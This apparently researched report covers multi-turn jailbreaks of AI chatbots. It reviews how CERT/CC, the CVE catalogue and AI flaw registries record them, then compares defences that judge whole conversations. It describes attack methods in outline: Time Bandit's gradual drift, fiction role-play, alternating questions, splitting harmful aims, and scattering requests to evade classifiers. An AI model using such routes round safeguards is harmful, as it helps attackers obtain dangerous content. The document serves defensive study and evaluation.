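None of these sources gives a count of successful attacks that can be compared with the number of attempts. Cisco Talos counted sessions in a few cases, Google counted prompts in one campaign, and Anthropic counted target organisations and break-ins. These counts cannot be added together, and a break-in is not the same as a model agreeing to help. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the failed attempts, including those by people who gave up after one refusal and were never noticed.

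Much of the information that might fill these gaps stays inside companies. OpenAI banned the accounts of the users who asked about poisons but did not notify law enforcement. US law does not generally require a report in such cases, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. OpenAI says it contacts the authorities when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would require developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department, within seven days, security incidents involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, according to DonanımHaber. Fraud, ordinary hacking and the misuse of a shop's chatbot would mostly fall outside those categories.

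## How do security bodies record and classify these attacks?

Security bodies have not settled on one way to record multi-turn attacks. CERT/CC, the US coordination centre, has published notes that treat three jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. The main public catalogue of software flaws includes a prompt injection in a customer chatbot, but OpenAI will not give jailbreaks a number in that catalogue. This matters to deployers, who often learn from such records that a product they use has a flaw. The main standards call for adversarial testing, but Cisco says they do not specify whether testers should use one message or several.

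### The ordinary route for a software flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it privately to the supplier. The supplier confirms the problem and prepares a fix, while the finder agrees to keep the flaw private for a limited time, called an embargo. The supplier then releases a corrected version and publishes an advisory, often crediting the finder. If several suppliers share the flaw, a coordinator can contact all of them. CERT/CC has done this since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026).

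During this process, the flaw usually receives a CVE ID, a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign these IDs, and many of them are suppliers that number flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) lists private notification, an embargo and a coordinated publication date among the common elements of a disclosure policy, but the programme does not require any particular policy.

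An assessor also scores the flaw's severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity (whether data and behaviour stay correct) and availability. Companies use the ID, the score and the list of affected versions to decide what to update first.

This route works best when a product has numbered versions and the same input always triggers the flaw. A hosted chatbot may meet neither condition, because the provider can change the model or its filters without releasing an update for customers to install, and the same conversation can end in a refusal one day and an answer the next.

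### Two jailbreak notes from CERT/CC

CERT/CC notified OpenAI of a ChatGPT jailbreak known as "Time Bandit" on 16 December 2024 and published note VU#733789 about it on 30 January 2025. According to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), the attacker first established a setting for the conversation and then gradually moved to a forbidden subject. One form of the attack worked for users who had not logged in, which limits what OpenAI could have achieved by suspending accounts.

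When CERT/CC tried the attack, ChatGPT removed the user's message and said it violated the usage policies, then answered it anyway. This happened several times in a row. CERT/CC does not explain why, but one component had apparently flagged the request without stopping the model from replying. A defence that checks the whole conversation would not help if the application still let the model answer flagged requests.

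Like an ordinary vulnerability note, this one has a number and a named finder, Dave Kuszmar, and it records that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw. But it has no CVE ID, severity score or corrected version. CERT/CC also does not describe the mitigation, so a company with its own chatbot built on GPT-4o could not tell from the note whether that chatbot had become safer. CERT/CC quotes an OpenAI spokesperson in the text but states in its vendor table that it has received no statement from the company, perhaps because the spokesperson replied outside the centre's reporting system.

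The second note, CERT/CC's VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (25 April 2025), covers two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services with almost the same wording. The first relies on fiction and belongs with the role-play attacks in Cisco's classification. It affects ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second, in which the attacker alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions, affects the same services except Meta AI.

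CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought their systemic nature increased the risk. One bad answer from one chatbot may do little harm, but when the same wording works on almost every chatbot, a deployer can't avoid the problem by switching model suppliers.

| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement in vendor table |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
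| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

CERT/CC lists Microsoft's Copilot service as affected by both jailbreaks, but Microsoft does not appear in the vendor table. CERT/CC also wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but the table contains only DeepSeek's statement. The table lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of the two jailbreaks, which contradicts CERT/CC's text.

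### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

DeepSeek's reply probably explains the contradiction. The company had concluded that the model invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the report, so no real information had leaked. It therefore considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability". DeepSeek did not deny that the jailbreak worked, and it promised to keep improving the model's protection.

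The CVE rules partly support this position. They define a vulnerability partly as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a chatbot writes instructions for making a drug, nobody has read or altered a private record or taken the service offline. The rules advise against counting behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. They also advise against counting the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection", unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. Guardrails that classify text are imperfect, and trained refusals arguably are too.

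OpenAI (2025) similarly excluded jailbreaks and other unsafe model behaviour from CVE assignment in a policy dated 20 November 2025, and asked people to report them through separate channels. The company also generally assigns no CVE IDs to flaws on its own servers. Time Bandit would have been ineligible on both grounds. However, OpenAI's decision does not necessarily bind others. Under an earlier revision of the CVE rules, numbering authorities were not to decide whether to assign an ID solely on the type of technology, including AI, and another authority with suitable scope could assign one if the first declined.

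There are practical reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of the CVE catalogue. CVE IDs mainly help people who have something to update, which users of a hosted chatbot usually don't. Attackers can also reword a jailbreak endlessly, so listing each version separately would fill the catalogue with entries that add little information. The catalogue's staff and contributors are already busy. At a July forum on AI-enabled discovery of flaws, held by the CVE Program (2026), participants said that rising numbers of reports were adding to the work of checking reports, assigning IDs and fixing flaws.

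People who want to count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities can cite the second half of the CVE definition, which covers "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy and does not require a faulty line of code. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI "flaw" in almost the same words, but includes policies on safety and other undesirable effects. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a rule on what a chatbot may write is a security policy. There is a fairly good case that a ban on weapon instructions is one, but a weaker case for a kitchenware shop's rule that its chatbot must not plan holidays.

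The weaker objection seems to be that a jailbreak can't be guaranteed to work again. Some ordinary software flaws also appear only intermittently, and testers handle them by trying many times. Someone reporting a jailbreak could do the same and state how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

The lack of a version that fixes the problem is more serious, because a provider can rarely show that it has blocked every variation. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google thinks disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for their developers, so he has a professional interest, as Google does. Even if he is right about some classes, blocking known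 examples is a mitigation and gives no assurance about the next class.

Time Bandit also shows that a jailbreak can expose a more ordinary fault. ChatGPT detected and removed a message but still answered it, so the failure was in enforcement. That looks much like the faulty implementation that the CVE rules make an exception for.

This argument is older than the two notes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had observed that machine-learning flaws are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws, because data shapes the model, but can still be easy to exploit. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a separate disclosure process for AI. A September article published by the trade association techUK (2025) went further, predicting that the CVE process would not work for AI threats.

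The CVE Program has tried to adapt by forming an AI working group in August 2024 to advise on which AI problems should receive IDs, according to the security vendor Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. The group believes that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, according to CVE Board minutes. The group's draft playbook covers both prompt injection and bugs in loading model files.

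A reasonable compromise would be to give an ID to an attack that makes a named product misuse its tools or reveal real data, but not to one that only produces forbidden text. Deployers would still need to hear about text-only attacks, because a chatbot may inherit the weakness from its underlying model. A CERT/CC note can warn them even if the definition remains unsettled.

### A customer chatbot in the CVE catalogue

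In March 2026, a flaw in Millie, a customer chatbot made by the company 1millionbot, received a CVE ID even though it was much closer to a jailbreak than that compromise would allow. David Utón Amaya found that users could evade the chatbot's restrictions with a specially constructed question. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2026-4399 Detail*, describes an attacker who obtains prohibited or off-topic information, or runs unrelated tasks using 1millionbot's resources or its OpenAI account. This is essentially the free use that Alonso demonstrated on a comics shop's chatbot.

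Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reserved the ID on 18 March and published it on 31 March. By then 1millionbot had fixed the flaw in version 3.6.0, according to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026). The case went through every stage of the usual process, and it shows that a supplier that sells a versioned product can fix a prompt injection in a numbered release. INCIBE does not describe what 1millionbot changed, so it is unclear whether rewording the question would defeat the fix.

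GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, reproduces the full record, which contains assessments by both INCIBE and NVD. The two assessments differ on nearly everything a defender might look up.

| | INCIBE | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 8.7, using CVSS 4.0 | 7.5, using CVSS 3.1 |
| Harm to confidentiality | High | None |
| Harm to integrity | None | High |
| Type of weakness | Improper neutralisation of input used for LLM prompting (CWE-1427) | Command injection (CWE-77) |
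| Affected versions | 3.6.0 | Before 3.6.0 |

The two scores come from different versions of the scoring system, so the gap between them means little. The assessors' disagreement about the type of harm is more informative. The description mentions both prohibited information, which suggests a loss of confidentiality, and off-topic tasks, which suggest a loss of integrity. Neither category really covers the cost of someone else using the model for free. CVSS 3.1 gives confidentiality and integrity equal weight, so a reader who saw only the 7.5 would not know that the assessors disagreed.

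The labels in the fourth row come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw. INCIBE chose CWE-1427, which was written with language models in mind, but even that label may not suit jailbreaks. Jailbreaking may have a different root cause, according to the label's guidance in *Common Weakness Enumeration*, published by CIRCL, a Luxembourg incident-response centre.

INCIBE listed the wrong affected versions in its machine-readable record, although NVD's range is correct. INCIBE's web notice says that versions before 3.6.0 are vulnerable, but the record lists 3.6.0 as affected and all other versions as unaffected by default. A scanner that relied on that record would flag the repaired version and pass the vulnerable ones.

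INCIBE published a second Millie flaw on the same day. Anyone with the ID number of another user's conversation could read it without credentials. INCIBE scored this flaw at 7.0, lower than the prompt injection, partly because an attacker first needs the ID number. Many companies would worry more about strangers reading their customers' conversations than about someone getting free answers, so they should not rely on the scores alone to decide which flaw to fix first.

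On the day of publication, the US cyber security agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the prompt injection, though it judged that attackers could automate it. No field in the record gives the number of turns in the attack. Anyone looking for multi-turn attacks in the catalogue would have to read the descriptions, and Millie's description does not make the number of turns clear.

### Registries for AI flaws

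Several organisations run reporting systems intended for AI. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels, including developers' own forms, security coordinators and public databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields at OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that also takes incident reports. Many AI researchers were unaware of some of these channels or did not know which applied to a particular flaw.

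Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it, but most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. In Cisco's tests of Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks halved when reasoning was switched on, so a developer who tested the wrong setting could easily conclude that a genuine attack did not work. For a multi-turn attack, the full transcript would also help the developer.

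The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) separates a "report", which documents one occurrence, from a "vulnerability", which is a recurring failure. Its *Database* contains no new vulnerability records under its current scope because, its maintainers say, the definition of an AI vulnerability "is still evolving". Meanwhile, they have been publishing reports. The 2026 list of reports begins with 58 advisories, mostly for ordinary software flaws that already had CVE IDs. More than 60 entries with "jailbreak" in the title follow, including one for Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. A few titles mention escalation, but the list does not separate single-turn from multi-turn attacks.

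A newer system, FLARE-AI, is meant to connect these registries. A user fills in one form for any kind of AI flaw or incident and chooses which organisations should receive it. The system grew out of a 2024 workshop and a campaign for shared reporting that Longpre and Appel (2025) announced the following March in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It was still a demonstration then and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

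One of the connected systems belongs to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre's staff will review the reports and contact other affected companies where necessary, and they can issue CVE IDs or vulnerability notes. This should help most with attacks like the two in VU#667211, which affected many vendors at once. In that case, X heard about the problem a month after the first companies did.

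Companies may not respond to a jailbreak report even when it reaches them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

Developers also do not grade the reports they accept on a common scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers often use unpublished criteria and have a reason to understate severity, since a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. Anthropic has published a severity framework in collaboration with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, but it covers only jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks.

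### British advice on safeguard bypasses

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) use the term "safeguard bypass" for attacks that get past a model's protections. The term lets them borrow from vulnerability disclosure without first deciding whether every jailbreak is a vulnerability. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* describes their joint post, published in September 2025, as exploring how far cyber security methods can help with generative AI.

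Professional Security reports that the NCSC and AISI set out principles for programmes that accept reports of safeguard bypasses, whether or not they pay for them. The two bodies based these principles partly on the NCSC's toolkit for software flaws and partly on AISI's experience judging a red-teaming contest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a developer should clearly define what counts as a bypass, deal with the weaknesses it can find itself before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

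The NCSC and AISI supported such programmes but warned that sorting through reports could take considerable effort and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They also left open how to judge severity without knowing where the model is deployed. This is hard because, as with the bank's three designs, the harm depends on what the deployer has connected to the model.

They do not expect disclosure to eliminate bypasses. In their joint post, they acknowledge that safeguards "aren't foolproof" (quoted in Parsons, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*). Parsons was writing for Intigriti, which sells bug bounty services. Computer Weekly reports that every system AISI tested was vulnerable to some sort of bypass.

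The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and the government intends to use it as the basis for a European technical standard. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection, which relies on planted instructions, as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software.

### Do the standards require multi-turn testing?

Conley and Chang of Cisco say that the main standards and laws do not specify multi-turn testing: the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST (the US standards institute), NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) and Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Cisco has a commercial interest in this claim, which is a summary from May 2026 and not a clause-by-clause analysis, so a company with legal duties should check the current texts.

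According to Cisco, NIST's framework and its companion profile for generative AI call for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The Cyber AI Profile links AI risk management to NIST's general cyber security framework. Cisco dates this profile to December 2025 but still called it "forthcoming" in May 2026, so the version Cisco described may not have been final.

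Article 15 has more force because it is law. Cisco summarises it as requiring robustness and cyber security testing from December 2027. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which probably would not include an assistant that answers questions about saucepans.

Conley and Chang note that the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and leaks of the system prompt among the most critical risks. MITRE ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, including prompt injection, but they say that it does not define how to measure whether a particular model is susceptible. A company could use both to decide what to test, but it would still have to decide for itself how many turns to test.

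If Cisco's reading is correct, a company could send its chatbot a few thousand single messages and reasonably claim to have done adversarial testing. GPT-5.4 would have looked very safe in such a test, although its multi-turn result was much weaker. A customer who wants to know how well a chatbot resists attacks over a conversation therefore has to ask for multi-turn results, along with the test settings and number of turns.

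## How can a defence judge a whole conversation?

A defence can judge a whole conversation by reading the transcript, checking each draft reply against earlier messages, keeping a running suspicion score, or working out what the user seems to want. Developers can also train the model on multi-turn examples or limit how much of the conversation it receives. Some of these designs stopped most attacks in tests. The better results came from checks built for conversations, though some of those checks also blocked many harmless users. Giving the transcript to an ordinary safety classifier achieved little.

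### What the check receives

A per-message check computes a risk score from the newest message alone:

sₜ = f(qₜ)

Here qₜ is the user's message at turn t, and f is the classifier. The check blocks the message if sₜ exceeds a limit. A conversation-aware check also uses the history, Hₜ₋₁:

sₜ = g(Hₜ₋₁, qₜ)

If the check runs after the model has drafted a reply but before the user sees it, it can use the draft, dₜ, as well:

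sₜ = g(Hₜ₋₁, qₜ, dₜ)

When the kitchenware shop's customer asked the assistant to turn "that" into a plan, the first check could not have identified what "that" referred to, but the second and third could have. The third would also have had access to the itinerary.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, use the third form and define when the check should act. They call a conversation harm-enabling once it and the draft reply together contain enough information for a capable person to achieve the harmful aim, and they label the first such turn t*. Blocking at t* keeps the last necessary piece from the attacker. Blocking earlier may turn away someone who was only curious, and after t* the attacker already has enough information. A harmless conversation has no t*, so the check should never block it.

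Two conversations with identical user messages can have different values of t*, because the model may give general advice in one and working details in the other. A check that reads only the users' messages cannot tell these conversations apart. The definition is less useful for offensive or off-topic replies, where a single reply causes all the harm.

Li and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a monitor report how much of the conversation it observed and the earliest point at which anyone could have identified the harmful aim. Without the second figure, readers could judge a monitor slow when there was nothing to detect earlier.

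The results also depend on how far attackers could adapt. Most automated attackers change their messages in response to the chatbot's replies, including refusals that a defence has caused. An attacker who studies the defence and designs an attack to evade it is harder to stop, but few of the tests below included one.

### Giving a classifier the transcript

The simplest design sends the transcript to an existing safety classifier. Shen and colleagues tried this with Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, two models that label text as safe or unsafe, giving each the history, the newest message and the draft reply. The attacks came from a program that splits a harmful aim into innocent-looking questions. Llama Guard missed 99.8% of these attacks and Qwen Guard 78.8%. Having another model summarise the conversation first made little difference. More text doesn't help a classifier much if it looks for unsafe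 wording and the text contains none.

Extra text can even hide the signal a detector looks for. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) adapts GradSafe, a detector for single messages, to conversations. GradSafe pairs the user's text with the word "Sure", as if the model were about to comply. It then calculates a gradient, which describes how the model's parameters should change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a text by how closely its gradient matches that direction.

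The researchers scored user messages one at a time, in groups of consecutive messages, and all together. They compared the 537 human-written jailbreaks from Scale's 2024 study with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. They also tested 149 successful Crescendo attacks. Each figure below is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

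| Messages scored together | Llama 3.1 8B, human-written attacks | Llama 3.1 8B, Crescendo | Qwen2.5-7B, human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, scoring more messages together made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues think the harmless messages diluted the signal from the harmful ones. On Qwen, it improved detection, although no setting did well. When scoring several messages together, the detector rated successful Crescendo attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversations. The user messages in these attacks were neutral and formal, and the unsafe material usually appeared in the model's replies, which this detector doesn't read.

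The choice of harmless conversations made a large difference. Against 183 harmless conversations written by a language model, the three-message version reached 0.98 on the same measure, and at its best threshold it flagged only 8.7% of them. At the same threshold, it flagged 90.9% of the real conversations. Some of those contained jailbreak templates, so not every flag was a mistake, but no company could run a chatbot that treated nine in ten conversations as attacks.

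The researchers did not test attacks designed to lower the detector's gradient score. Crescendo adapted only to Llama's replies, yet the detector still failed against it.

### Judging the reply before the user sees it

Shen and colleagues built a monitor called TurnGate that inspects each draft reply along with the whole conversation. To train it, they ran an automated attacker against commercial models on chemistry and cyber security, and recorded the turn at which the attacker had enough information. They paired these conversations with harmless ones that used similar technical terms. The complete set has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations.

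They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to pass or block each draft. A further stage of training rewarded the monitor for letting a conversation continue before t* and for blocking at t*, and penalised early blocks, missed attacks and any block in a harmless conversation. The table compares TurnGate with some of the alternatives on conversations kept out of its training.

| Check | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at t* |
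|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen Guard | 13.7% | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reading messages and replies | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only user messages | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on one label per conversation | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of attacks, roughly half of them before t*. Stopping a real attacker early does no harm, but TurnGate would also block an honest user who asked the same opening questions. It blocked about one in six harmless conversations. The researchers had chosen these to resemble attacks, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

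Training seems to have mattered more than access to the replies. When GPT-5.2 read the replies as well as the user's messages, it missed far more attacks but blocked fewer harmless conversations. Training on one label per conversation produced a monitor that caught nearly every attack but blocked 39% of harmless users. The main comparison does not include a version of TurnGate trained without the replies, so it does not show how much the replies contributed to TurnGate's success.

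The researchers also tested TurnGate against a live attacker that could backtrack and try another route whenever the monitor blocked it. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time with the smallest budget and nearly 68% with five times that budget. The larger budget gave a success rate of about 77% against a monitor that tries to infer the user's intention. If each try had a 26% chance of success, at least one of five independent tries would succeed about 78% of the time, so repetition alone could account for the rise. A deployer would probably need to combine a monitor like this with a limit on retries.

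TurnGate also depended on relevant training examples. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cyber security attacks, whereas one trained on cyber security missed 20.8%. For chemistry attacks, the version trained only on cyber security missed 41.2%, compared with 11.8% for the one trained on chemistry. So a bank could not assume that a monitor trained on dangerous chemistry would recognise fraud.

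### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used separate classifiers for input and output. Its developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had a language model generate training examples from it. The input classifier checked what the user had sent. The output classifier scored the reply without reading the request it answered, updating the score with each token (a word or part of a word), and could stop the reply partway through.

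To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. The attackers could adapt freely to the defence and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. They extracted some harmful information, but none of them got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. In one apparent success, the classifier flagged a reply but, as with Time Bandit, detection did not stop the answer, because a fault in the application let it deliver up to 128 more tokens.

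The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained a more practical version. It raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model without classifiers refused 14%. The human attackers had worked on the prototype, so their failure is weaker evidence that the practical version is secure.

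Later attackers got around this design by scattering a harmful request through a larger text and having the model reassemble it, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply in its full conversational context while the model is writing it.

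An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Attackers found 13 in about 695,000 queries to the older system and two in about 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell by about half, but with so few vulnerabilities the drop could be due to chance. At the old rate, the new system would have had about four, and two or fewer would occur about a fifth of the time. The time attackers needed is more encouraging. The only attack on the new system that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find, while four such attacks on the older system took an average of 27 hours.

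Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed by having a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Participants in the paid test made several hundred thousand queries without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. This did not prove the system secure, because experts outside the test did find universal jailbreaks, using considerable effort and automated tools.

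The final version adds a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks by people who could again adapt freely, nobody got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic with blocking turned off, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

This is the best evidence here from attackers who were trying to defeat the defence itself, although Anthropic was testing its own product. The results cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary users ask about in detail, so a low flag rate is easier to achieve than it would be for, say, a medical chatbot. The results also cover jailbreaks in general, so we can't tell from them how much the earlier turns contributed.

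### Adding up small suspicions

A running score lets several mildly suspicious messages set off an alarm together. One simple version is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

where sₜ is the score for the current turn, S₀ is zero, and k is an allowance that the check subtracts each time so that ordinary conversation does not build up a high total. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum.

Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.2, the alarm sounds above 0.6, and a per-message check blocks any message that scores above 0.5. An attacker's five messages score between 0.20 and 0.45. A student asks harmless chemistry questions that score 0.30 each because they mention hazardous substances.

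| Turn | Attacker's turn score | Attacker's total | Student's turn score | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.45 | **0.70** | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 6 | – | – | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 7 | – | – | 0.30 | **0.70** |

The per-message check never flags the attacker, but the attacker's running score passes 0.6 at turn five. The student's also passes 0.6, at turn seven. Raising k to 0.3 would keep the student's running score at zero, but the attacker's would be only 0.30 after five turns. If the attacker's later messages each scored 0.45, the running score would not pass 0.6 until turn eight.

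A running score also depends on the accuracy of the turn scores that go into it. If every part of a divided task scores 0.2 or less, the total never rises above zero. Scoring each turn using the history as well as the newest message would help, because a question that looks innocent alone may not look innocent after the previous four.

Adding up scores across a conversation achieves little if individual messages already reveal the attack. *HRGuard* (2026), a defence against manipulation in relationships, combines a limit on each turn's score, a limit on the cumulative score and a set of signs that trigger it immediately. In its tests, the turn limit alone worked about as well as the whole combination, because the attackers' messages scored well above the limits. The researchers mostly applied the rules to existing scores without generating new conversations, so the attackers could not adapt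 to each rule.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a more elaborate score that requires no training. One prompted model rates the newest message from 1 to 5. Another reads the full history and judges whether the user is escalating towards something harmful. A third sometimes checks whether the chatbot's last reply might have helped. The system combines the results as

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × M

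where R is the rating of the newest message and M is larger if the previous turn's checks of the history or the reply raised concerns. If the newest message looks harmless (R = 1), M counts in full. If the message is already plainly dangerous (R = 5), M adds nothing. The system also adds a penalty when the score fails to drop over three turns. The chatbot answers normally up to 2.0, answers with extra restrictions up to 3.5, and refuses above that. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

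The researchers compared THRD with PROACT and SAGE, two single-turn defences that they applied to each turn separately. The table shows the success rates of two automated attacks, X-Teaming and Tempest, on harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Model and attack | No defence | PROACT | SAGE | THRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, X-Teaming | 100% | 63.5% | 86.2% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, X-Teaming | 86.7% | 47.4% | 17.5% | 1.6% |
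| Qwen2.5-7B, Tempest | 84.3% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, Tempest | 84.7% | 2.4% | 6.7% | 0.6% |

THRD did far better than the single-turn defences against X-Teaming, but PROACT did almost as well as THRD against Tempest. Some multi-turn attacks evidently contain at least one message that a per-message check can catch.

Removing parts of THRD shows more clearly what the history contributes. Against X-Teaming on Llama, the complete system let 1.6% of attacks succeed. The rate was 26.1% without the history check, and 33.3% without either the history or the reply check. Rating each message alone therefore prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the history and reply checks prevented most of the rest. Ma and colleagues also report that more than 70% of first refusals came at turn two or later, but this is weaker evidence because a per-message check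 could also have refused at turn two.

On XSTest, a set of harmless messages that resemble dangerous ones, THRD raised refusals from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama. A typical mistake was flagging the word "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. These tests used single messages, so they do not measure how often one false alarm would permanently end a harmless conversation. THRD also added 15 to 22 seconds to each turn on the researchers' hardware.

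The attackers in these tests adapted to the chatbot's replies but did not design their attacks specifically to beat THRD. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who optimised against THRD's prompts or scoring could do better, as could one who spread their intent over a much longer conversation.

### Working out what the user wants

Another design uses a separate model to identify the user's underlying aim. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a moderator fine-tuned on conversations that people had annotated for hidden intent. The moderator passes a warning about the danger to the chatbot's model, which then writes the reply. In tests, this reduced the success rate of common multi-turn attacks by 51.2%.

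*TRACE* (2026) has the model collect clues from the whole dialogue and weigh two hypotheses about the user's intent before it chooses how to respond. Weighing both is sensible because a chemistry student and an attacker may ask several of the same questions, and a model told to look only for hidden malice can find it in almost any conversation.

Shen and colleagues prompted several models to infer the user's intention from the conversation, without showing them the chatbot's replies. GPT-5.2 missed 62.3% of attacks and blocked 24.8% of harmless conversations. GPT-OSS-120B missed only 4.5% of attacks but blocked 97.7% of harmless conversations.

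A mistaken warning to the model does less damage than a mistaken block, because the user still gets a reply. Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, tested warnings on medical questions from patients. An automated attacker had four turns to get unsafe answers from GPT-4.1-mini, using tactics such as claims of urgency or medical authority. A classifier with access to the conversation looked for the intent behind each message and assigned the message to one of five kinds of medical risk or to a harmless category. If it found a risk, the application added a note to the message with the name of the risk and instructions for how the model should behave.

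| Unsafe replies | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Classifier and warning | 17.2% | 46.1% | 29.0% | 26.6% |

By turn four, the classifier chose the correct category less than half the time. The warnings still worked fairly well, because the classifier usually detected a risk even when it put it in the wrong medical category. It missed at most 7.1% of the attacking messages at any turn.

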